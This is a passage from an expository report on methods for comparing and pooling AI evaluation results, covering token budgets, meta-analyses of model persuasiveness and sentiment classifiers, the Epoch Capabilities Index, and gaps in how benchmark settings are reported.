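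The total number of tokens also depends on how they are counted. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents a budget of 5 million tokens, but counts each output token twice and each cached input token (text the system has recently processed and stored) as a tenth of a token. Suppose a run uses 4 million cached input tokens, 500,000 new ones and 100,000 output tokens. The unweighted count is 4.6 million, which uses up nearly the whole budget. The weighted count is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.1 million, which leaves most of it.

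### Deeper runs or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or on several shorter ones. This is the closest counterpart in AI evaluation to a substitution effect in a diet, because each run can be longer only if there are fewer of them. Write B for the total budget, k for the number of runs and d for the tokens in each run (its depth). Then B = k × d, so

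log B = log k + log d

In logarithms, the total is the sum of its parts, as energy intake is. Suppose the score depends on the two parts like this:

score = a log d + b log k

Here a is the effect of deeper runs when their number stays the same, which is an addition effect. Substituting log k = log B − log d gives

score = (a − b) log d + b log B

With the total fixed, the effect of depth is a − b, a substitution effect. The same algebra applies to sugars when total energy is fixed. The model is a reasonable approximation for some benchmarks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

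McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting the total. They compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it:

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
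| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On FrontierMath, lengthening runs from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises the score by 11.7 points if the number of runs stays the same, but lowers it by 2.8 points if one long run replaces ten short ones. A reviewer who pooled studies of "longer runs" would therefore need to know whether the evaluators had held the number of runs or the total number of tokens fixed.

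The substitution effect also depends on the total token budget. Below the budgets in the last column, one long run does better than ten short ones, because a tenth of a small budget is too little to make much progress. The effect differs between models too. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

Ten runs give the judge ten chances to accept an incorrect answer, but this explains little of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. When McFadyen and colleagues checked the judge against two stronger models, they found it had accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

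The best way to divide a token budget may lie between one long session and many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran agents for up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, where a solution can always improve. They compared solutions in pairs and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. On a shape-packing puzzle, they divided 100 million tokens between one, three or ten sessions. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one session and 355 higher than ten, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Agents at first improved faster by continuing a session than by repeatedly starting afresh, but later improved more slowly. Liu and colleagues used the crossover point to choose the session length.

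### Caps and the tokens a model uses

A token cap is part of the test conditions, but the number of tokens a model uses is partly a result of the test. One evaluator may report "10 million tokens" as a limit and another as measured consumption. Liu and colleagues wanted every agent to use the whole 100 million tokens, so they resumed any session that ended early. Their results estimate how agents perform after a given number of tokens, while an ordinary capped score estimates how they perform when they can stop before reaching the cap.

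Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) found in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* that the token budget can change which model scores higher. They gave four fairly small models between 64 and 4,096 output tokens to answer each question. On a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% with 256 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3% and Llama no more than 80.2%.

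On harder maths problems with a budget of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS ranked first when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen-3 32B ranked first on the questions that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both measures legitimate, the first for success within the budget and the second for ability given enough tokens. The second is harder to interpret because the questions that every model finishes tend to be easier, and the set of questions changes with the models being compared.

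They also report that on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, a correct answer became wrong at a higher cap, even though the model had finished its answer both times. They attribute this to overthinking. But a cap that only cuts off output can't change an answer that finished before reaching it, and they had turned off random sampling. Unless the models could see their caps, variation in the service that ran them seems a more likely cause.

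Evaluators also differ in how they score unfinished runs. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a failure if it reaches the cap without a correct answer. Wiedmann and colleagues leave unfinished runs out of the average. On their RNA-folding task, agents finished 61.7% of runs, and those runs averaged 0.628. Counting the unfinished runs as zero would have lowered the average to 0.39. A reviewer who sees only "average score, 20-minute limit" can't tell which method the evaluators used.

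### Matched budgets, matched costs and full curves

An evaluator who wants comparable results can give every model the same budget, compare models at the same cost, or publish the whole success curve.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress with matched token budgets, over a wide range of budgets and with the same rules for submission and feedback. This keeps the estimand the same for every model and does not depend on prices. But the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text and computation, because tokenisers divide text differently and larger models usually do more computation per token.

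Matching costs is more useful to a buyer. Batzner and colleagues collected accuracy and cost for several combinations of model and harness:

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $0.70 per task |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $1.00 per task |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 in total |
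| CORE-Bench Hard | Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 in total |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 in total |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 in total |

These are the amounts the agents happened to spend, so the comparison is not yet matched on cost. In the first two pairs that doesn't matter, because one harness is cheaper and at least as accurate. With Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent is 9 points more accurate but costs $80 more. Both harnesses cost about $8 per percentage point of accuracy, and these figures don't show which would be more accurate if both had $332 to spend. To find out, the evaluators would have to cap spending or record how accuracy rose with cost during the runs.

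Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on cybersecurity tests, proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On hard tasks it starts high, because few attempts succeed on a small budget. It then falls, and rises again once most of the extra spending goes on runs that will never succeed. Stopping at the lowest point is economical but could miss rare successes that matter in a safety evaluation. Costs also go out of date, because companies change their prices.

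A full curve serves more purposes than either. A buyer can look up the score at the budget they can afford, and a government worried about well-funded attackers can look it up at the highest budget. The curve also shows whether the score was still rising when the evaluation ended. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. The main drawback is expense, because a reliable curve needs many tasks and several runs of each. In the earlier tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost AISI about $10 and none cost more than $60.

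Full curves of score against token budget solve much of the conversion problem. If one study stopped at 2.5 million tokens and another published a curve up to 50 million, a reviewer can read the second study's score at 2.5 million and pool the two. This works if both evaluators counted tokens in the same way, allowed the same submissions and did not tell the models their budgets. The reviewer can convert only to the smaller budget, because no one observed how the first study's models would have done with more tokens. To make this conversion possible, an evaluator needs to publish only whether each run succeeded and how many tokens it had used by then.

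## Reviews and indices that have already pooled AI results

Several teams have already pooled AI results, mostly using published averages rather than data on individual runs. Some use ordinary meta-analysis, and others fit a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale. The dietary checks apply to both.

### Are language models more persuasive than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared how persuasive language models and people were. Each result was converted to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, with a small correction for sample size. Seven papers with 17,422 participants supplied 12 estimates. A random-effects model gave g = 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 and an I² of 76%.

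The estimand is a substitution effect, the effect of hearing from a model instead of a person. Hölbling and colleagues excluded papers that did not compare the two directly, so they did not mix addition and substitution effects. But they did not record who the human persuaders were. In one study, the persuaders had incentives to succeed, which makes them a stronger comparison group than people with no reason to try hard.

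Hölbling and colleagues took one estimate per experiment, preferring the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. This rule was better than the "most adjusted" rule in the dietary audit, but the outcomes still range from following advice in a quiz to rating how effective a vaccine message seemed.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts these outcomes on one scale, but the standard deviation can depend on the analysis. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 4 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, so g is 0.20. If the researchers adjust for participants' earlier opinions, and these explain 64% of the variation, the remaining standard deviation is 12. Converting the adjusted test result in the usual way then gives a g of 0.33, although the message still raises support by 4 points. Hölbling and colleagues converted test statistics as well as means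 and did not record which covariates each study had adjusted for, so readers can't tell whether any of the 12 estimates is inflated in this way.

They did not record model settings either, such as how randomly the model chose its words. They recorded message length in three bands (under 200 words, 200 to 500 words, and dialogues of several rounds) but did not test its effect. Their data could not have separated the effect of length from that of the model, because the five comparisons with messages under 200 words are exactly the five that used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In a meta-regression that also included domain and format, g was 0.22 higher for these older models than for GPT-4 models. That difference could equally be due to the shorter messages.

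That meta-regression accounts for 82% of the variance between studies and lowers I² to 36%, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because it has six coefficients and the 12 estimates fall into only seven combinations of format, domain and model. For the quiz study, whose authors concluded that the model was *more* persuasive than people, the coefficients predict 0.44 − 0.27 − 0.24 = −0.07, a slight advantage for people. Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. When they tested model, format and domain one at a time, none had a significant effect.

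The 12 estimates also vary widely around the near-zero average. If they had equal weight, the reported interval and I² would imply a prediction interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.28, so a new comparison could favour either side. The newest model in the data is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to current models.

### The same question, pooled by an automated system

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, used this meta-analysis to test a system of language-model agents that carries out a whole review, from the literature search to the pooled estimate. The run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. They compare its result with the human one:

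| | Hölbling and colleagues | AutoSynthesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |

The columns come from two separate reviews, and at least four things differ between them besides who did the work.

AutoSynthesis had a broader question and looked for comparisons with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which could include a neutral message that does not try to persuade. The effect of a persuasive message compared with a neutral one is closer to an addition effect, and is probably larger than the effect of replacing a human persuader. The published tables do not list each study's control, so a reader can't count how many estimates are of each kind.

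The papers also differ. AutoSynthesis found five of the seven papers in the human review. One of the two it missed contained two experiments with 8,411 participants, nearly half the human review's total. AutoSynthesis added three other papers, one of which the lead author of the human review judged irrelevant.

Another of the additions seems to be an earlier version of a paper that was already included. Both are by Bai and colleagues, and both report experiments on a smoking ban (with GPT-3), an assault weapons ban (with GPT-3.5) and several policies (with GPT-3.5). If these are the same experiments, AutoSynthesis counted them twice, and they supply 6 of its 20 estimates and 6 of the 7 in its politics subgroup.

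Finally, AutoSynthesis included several outcomes from the same participants. It took three estimates from each of two vaccine experiments, and both compliance and accuracy from the quiz experiments. An ordinary random-effects model treats these estimates as independent, so it counts an experiment with three outcomes as three experiments. Compliance and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When a persuader successfully argues for a wrong answer, compliance rises and accuracy falls.

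Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the literature search. But even when both reviews extracted a result from the same study, the values often differed. The correlation between the seven matched estimates was 0.69.

They regard the two pooled results as similar because the gap is below 0.20, a tolerance used in research on reanalysis. With a benchmark of 0.02, that tolerance would accept anything from −0.18 to 0.22. Readers would conclude from the human review that models and people do not clearly differ in persuasiveness, but from the automated one that models are more persuasive. The human review is the better guide for someone deciding whether to replace human persuaders with a model, because all its estimates bear directly on that decision.

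AutoSynthesis carries out part of the first dietary check, because its planning agent has to name the treatment and the control before the search begins. But the agent is also instructed to keep the inclusion criteria broad, which encourages it to mix estimands.

### The average accuracy of sentiment classifiers

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, pooled results for programs that classify tweets by sentiment, for example as positive or negative. The programs are older than today's chatbots. They collected 195 accuracies from 20 studies, and the pooled accuracy was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.85). Their model has a separate level for results from the same study, so it does not treat those results as independent.

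Chance explains almost none of the variation. The heterogeneity statistic Q is 518,042, whereas chance alone would give about 194. Of the remaining variation, 71% is between studies and 29% is within them.

An accuracy of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of tweets. If 80% of the tweets are negative, a program that always answers "negative" scores 0.80. If only half are negative, the same program scores 0.50, and a score of 0.80 is a real achievement. A simple correction is

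corrected accuracy = (accuracy − share of the largest class) / (1 − share of the largest class)

which gives 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. To apply it, a reviewer needs only one extra number from each study, but some studies did not report the number.

Rohde and colleagues tried to explain the variation with 12 study characteristics. The model that best balanced fit and complexity, by a standard criterion, included three of them: the type of algorithm, the language of the tweets and the number of sentiment classes. It explained 34% of the variance between studies and 23% of the variance within them.

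Some of this reflects the difficulty of the task. The coefficients imply that a traditional algorithm classifies English tweets with an accuracy of about 87% when there are two classes and 75% when there are three or ten. Guessing is also less accurate with more classes. A model with algorithm type as its only predictor explained 23% of the variance within studies but none of the variance between studies. This makes sense if researchers usually try several algorithms on the same tweets, because the task is then the same for each algorithm.

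About two thirds of the variance between studies remains unexplained, and the meta-regression does not show how much of it comes from the mix of classes. For studies in which one class made up more than 90% of the tweets, the estimated effect has a confidence interval from −2.4 to 2.0. That is wider than the full range of possible accuracies, which runs from 0 to about 1.6 on the transformed scale used. The model had 29 coefficients, and although there are 195 results, there are only about 20 data points for a characteristic that varies mainly between studies.

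Some studies took their correct answers from human annotators and others from a word list. With a word list, accuracy measures agreement with the list. Rohde and colleagues suspect that using a word list inflates accuracy, though their estimate of the effect is far from significant. They conclude that accuracy is an inadequate basis for comparing studies and recommend that researchers also publish a *confusion matrix*, which shows how often the program gave each label to tweets of each class. No such table was available for 77% of the results.

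### Linking benchmarks through shared models

A simple average gives the same credit for 80% on an easy benchmark as for 80% on a hard one. *Item response theory*, developed for students who sit different exams, avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the test and the ability of the test-taker together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI with this formula:

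expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The log-odds of the predicted score are α(C − D).

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the scales. Suppose models P and Q score 50% and 73% on an easy benchmark, and models Q and R score 27% and 50% on a hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, then P has a capability of 0 and Q of 1, because 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1. Q's 27% corresponds to log-odds of −1, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2, and R has a capability of 2. P and R have no benchmark in common, so they can be compared only through Q. The statistical model predicts that R would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

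The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. Ho and colleagues fitted their version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

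Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in slope, which is how fast the expected score rises as a model's index rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The current version also estimates a range of plausible values for each model, instead of a single best fit.

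Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. A score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (40 − 25) / 75 = 20%. Epoch AI also raises scores on benchmarks with known errors, since even a perfect model could not reach 100% on them. The first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had an error rate of 43%. These steps remove one of the problems that affected the pooled accuracy of sentiment classifiers.

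A single number cannot represent models with different strengths. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. A model's index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks were used to test it. The weights can also be arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. Item-level data would solve this problem, and Batzner and colleagues have fitted an item response model to individual questions from three data sets. Ho and colleagues used averages because these are the only results available for many benchmarks.

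### Scores from different reasoning settings

Many models can answer with more or less reasoning, which changes their scores. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, Epoch AI keeps the highest one across reasoning settings and the companies that host the model. Its stated aim is to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, which is a clear estimand. But the highest recorded score also depends on how many settings someone tried. If four settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest of the four will be about 3 points too high on average.

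The index also combines Epoch AI's own tests with scores from independent leaderboards and from developers. Ho and colleagues note that the outside sources generally do not use the same harness for every model. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best results, and it relies on its own tests and the independent leaderboards to reduce this bias.

The formula has no term for the harness, the reasoning setting or the token budget. The effects of differences in these go into a noise term, which has one standard deviation for each benchmark. This is reasonable if the differences are unrelated to which model took the test, but it may not be if they are tied to particular models.

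Two imaginary models perform equally well under the same conditions, and four benchmarks each have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Each model scores 50% with a small token budget and 62% with a large one. The difference is 0.5 in log-odds, or 5 index points.

| | Model X's scores | Model Y's scores | Estimate for X | Estimate for Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each model has a large budget on two benchmarks | 62, 50, 62, 50 | 50, 62, 50, 62 | about 142.5 | about 142.5 |
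| Only Y ever has a large budget | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 62, 62, 62, 62 | 140 | 145 |

The scores scatter when the budgets are mixed, but the comparison is fair. If Y always gets the large budget, the scores fit the formula perfectly, so the estimated noise is lower and Y seems 5 points more capable. If the pattern continued, more benchmarks would only make this lead look more certain. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, another evaluator.

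The error can also spread to models whose own scores are sound. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, suppose Q had a larger budget on the hard benchmark and scored 38% instead of 27%. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall from 2 to 1.5, and R's estimated capability would also fall from 2 to 1.5.

Something similar may have affected the index's best-known trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. These models usually write far more tokens before answering, so part of the rise may reflect larger token budgets. The extra tokens are unlikely to explain all the acceleration, since Ho and colleagues place its start several months before the rise of reasoning models. That date is uncertain, though, and their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the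 time on average in simulated data that had none.

The assumption about noise matters most where scores depend heavily on the budget, as they do in AISI's tests of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate index for cybersecurity, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none. A government that used such an index to judge risk would need to know whether the models had comparable budgets.

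One remedy is to treat each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, does this and replaces the single capability with four. The separate entries make the data very sparse, with scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The average test-taker has about six scores. To get stable results, the researchers had to assume that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones and that some groups of people are at least as able as others. Even then, 4 of their 10 runs placed the groups of people differently from the other six.

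### Keeping results apart

Some reviewers avoid a common scale and describe each result with its own conditions. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for AI research systems, gives each scoring task its own row in a table, even when two tasks come from the same paper, and records the evidence, judge and controls for each. For example, AutoSurvey, a system that writes literature surveys, has one row for quality as judged by language models and another for how well a model can answer questions from the text. It is hard to say what an average of the two results would measure.

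The case for keeping results apart is strongest when small scoring choices change the result and papers don't report them. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) examines image segmentation, in which a program marks the pixels that belong to an object. A common score is the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by their combined area. Suppose the overlap is 900 of 1,000 pixels in one image and 1 of 10 in another. Averaging the two images' scores gives 0.50, while adding up the pixels first gives 901 / 1,010 = 0.89. When papers omit such details, researchers often have to collect the original outputs and score them again, which is expensive.

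A shared label or scoring guide is not enough to make scores comparable. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that a 6 for a paper in one field may not mean the same as a 6 in another, even though the reviewers use the same form. A valid comparison needs a link, such as papers that both groups of reviewers have scored. The Epoch index has such links because some models were tested on several benchmarks. But a model's performance depends on its token budget, whereas a paper is the same for every reviewer, so the links are less reliable when a model's settings differ between benchmarks.

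Supporters of a common scale reply that without one there is often no comparison at all. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, so none covers the whole history of language models, and nobody is likely to rerun every old model on every new test. Ho and colleagues accept that capability is not really a single number, but chose the simplest model to see whether it would be informative. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, which were not among the benchmarks they fitted. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

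Others defend rough scales on similar grounds. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) rates different generations of benchmarks from 1 to 5 on how well they guard against leaked test questions, and describes the ratings as a heuristic that involves some subjective judgment. Such ratings are useful as long as nobody treats the difference between a 3 and a 4 as a measurement.

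A middle course is for an organisation to build an index from tests it runs itself. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one with published prompts and common settings, although reasoning models get a different degree of randomness from other models and developers can recommend their own. Such an index covers only the models and benchmarks that the organisation can afford to run.

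A rough scale can be trusted more for large differences than for small ones. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above the first GPT-4, while the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. The imaginary budget effect of 5 index points is also about 0.2 units. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4, but it could reorder the entire top ten.

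## Whether published evaluations report enough to check

For one of the dietary checks, a reviewer records what each study held fixed. In nutrition, this mostly takes patience. Ortega and colleagues could classify all 144 statistical models in their 82 studies because epidemiologists normally list the variables in a regression, even if they don't discuss how those variables change the estimand. Reviewers of AI results often can't find the equivalent information. The effect of a token limit or a number of attempts on a score is fairly clear, but the evaluators may not have reported the limit or the number.

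### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two published scores, about ten points apart, for the same model on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The teams that published them had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

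They then audited twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older ones in which a model only answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper, together with its public code repository, got a score of 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on up to five fields:

| Field | What it covers | Mean, eight agent benchmarks | Mean, four older benchmarks |
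| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark identity | version, choice of tasks, grading software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | model, date, randomness, how several attempts became one score | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, tool calls, time, money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
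| All fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The result for cost matters most for pooling. None of the eight agent papers gives the tokens, time or money that its test runs used, so a reader can't tell whether a score came from one cheap run or a long search. (The paper on AgentBench does give an approximate number of calls to the model, which the audit did not count as disclosure.)

The harness scores are harder to use. No paper got full marks, mainly because none identifies its software environment by a digest, a code that changes if anything in the environment changes. But a reviewer who wants to pool results needs the stopping rule more than the digest. AgentBench scored only 0.5 although it states its stopping rule, a limit of 8 to 35 turns depending on the type of task.

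One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and some of the scores are hard to reconcile. The paper on MBPP, an older programming benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reports the computation used in training. The original SWE-bench paper also reports training computation for one model, but it got 0. If MBPP had got 0 as well, the mean for the older benchmarks would be 0.59 instead of 0.66. Removing the harness field would lower the mean for agent benchmarks from the reported 0.38 to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the mean down. The auditor worked from only the abstract and the repository's documentation for two of the papers.

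The audit also covers papers that introduced benchmarks, but most scores that someone might pool come from developers' reports and from later papers that use those benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect newer reports of SWE-bench results to give more detail about the harness, but they did not check any. They call their work a pilot and think a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor.

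### A shared repository of results

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner and colleagues describe a repository that includes results from developers, leaderboards and papers. In May 2026 it held about 230,000 results, originally reported in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors convert each result to a common structure, or *schema*, with fields for who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and how to read the metric. Contributors can leave a field empty, and the schema then treats the setting as unknown instead of assuming a default.

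Batzner and colleagues calculated how often contributors had filled in each field, averaged over the 31 formats:

| Field | Average fill rate |
| --- | --- |
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |

Even the 23% for maximum tokens overstates how often a reviewer can find the token budget. The maximum tokens setting usually limits a single response, whereas a token budget covers a whole task, in which an agent may write hundreds of responses.

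Batzner and colleagues also report that 98% of individual results lack the inference platform. This is compatible with the 27% because the formats differ enormously in size. Suppose one format has 970 results, none of which include the platform, and three others have 10 results each. If every result in one of the small formats includes the platform and no result in the other two does, the average share over the four formats is 25%, but only 1% of all results include the platform.

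In the real repository, 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Across all sources, only about 2,400 results name a platform. Even if all of those came from alphaXiv, fewer than 1.5% of alphaXiv's results would name one. A reviewer who collects scores from many papers should therefore expect something closer to the 98%, which describes a typical result, than to the 27%, which describes a typical format.

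Neither figure measures how often evaluators failed to publish a setting, because an evaluator may have stated a token limit in an appendix and nobody copied it into the repository. A reviewer who reads the original papers will probably find more than the repository contains.

### What records of single questions can reveal

The schema also allows a companion file of item-level data, with the prompt, the model's answer, its score, the tokens used and any error. If contributors recorded several attempts at each question, a reviewer can calculate a best-of-K rate from these files. A hash of each question's text and reference answer lets the reviewer check that two evaluators asked the same questions.

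To test how useful such records are, Batzner and colleagues reran three fairly small models on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared every score with the official one. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 pairs of runs.

The three failures were all on a benchmark of questions about whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the new one each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but no question appeared in both. A newer version of a data-processing library had ordered the product pairs differently, so the same random seed selected different pairs. Anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions.

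On a reasoning benchmark, all the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero because the model had begun each answer with a line break, which the software treated as an instruction to stop. In the new run, the answers were not empty and some earned points.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores agreed. Both runs were supposed to sample five answers per question at random. The new run had five, but the official record contains only one, and its scores for "exact match" and "exact match at 5" are identical. Batzner and colleagues had therefore compared one attempt with five under the same label, the mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues found in research on attacks. On a hard test, two runs can also agree on 92% of questions even if their accuracy differs greatly, for example if one gets 2% right and the other 10%.

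The average scores alone could have shown that something differed between two runs, but not what it was. Even the item-level records were not always enough. Batzner and colleagues needed HELM's own log files to explain the empty answers, and they could not find the cause of some smaller differences.

Without records, researchers would have to rerun the evaluations. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in the repository would cost $221,000 to $368,000 with mid-priced or expensive models. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out the extra cost of agents, so the real cost would be much higher.

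### Making the gaps visible

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that combines this repository with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each result, a card shows which settings are missing, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. (A similarly named proposal from Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, is a format for short summaries of evaluations.)

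Reuel and colleagues analysed about 102,000 results, grouped by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, at least one of the settings they consider the minimum for repeating the test was missing. Maximum tokens were missing from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the minimum also includes the limits on each run, which were missing from every group. The data come largely from the same repository, so these figures do not independently confirm the low fill rates.

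Developers' own results had the least information. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse when developers report on their own models, but a rate of exactly zero could also mean that contributors copied developers' scores without the settings published alongside them.

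A reviewer can rarely find the missing information in a second report, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same for a test of 50 questions as for one of 5,000.

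When scores disagree, the card lists the recorded settings that differ, such as temperature, but it cannot list a token limit that nobody recorded. The minimum settings also leave out the number of attempts, so a best-of-K result can pass the check with no value for K unless the metric's name includes it.

Reuel and colleagues chose automatic extraction because evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Producing the cards this way takes evaluators almost no effort, but extraction can't recover a setting that was never published. For such a setting, the cards can only show readers what to ask for.

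### Guidance on budgets and attempts

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, makes the clearest request for token budgets. It asks developers to state "what resource ceilings were applied", such as maximum time or tokens, as well as the tools, the scaffolding and how they sampled answers. One statement can cover all the evaluations in a report, which is enough if every test had the same limit. However, readers cannot tell from a limit how many tokens the models used.

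The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 recommends that evaluators document how many trials they ran on each question and how they combined them, since a best-of-K rate, a majority vote and an average measure different things. It also recommends that they report the reasoning setting and keep full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers. It does not directly recommend reporting token budgets. It mentions that results depend on them and that this matters more for agents, but agent evaluations are outside its scope.

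Two evaluators could follow this guidance and still produce scores that a reviewer shouldn't pool. It tells them to keep the scoring the same across models, but allows different prompts and settings for each model if the aim is to find out what the model can do at its best. It also suggests adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and reporting the score on the remaining 20% to 30%, so that evaluators can't tune their prompts to the questions they report on. But on a benchmark of 100 questions, each evaluator might report a score on a different set of 25.

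NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider reporting item-level results as well as averages, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

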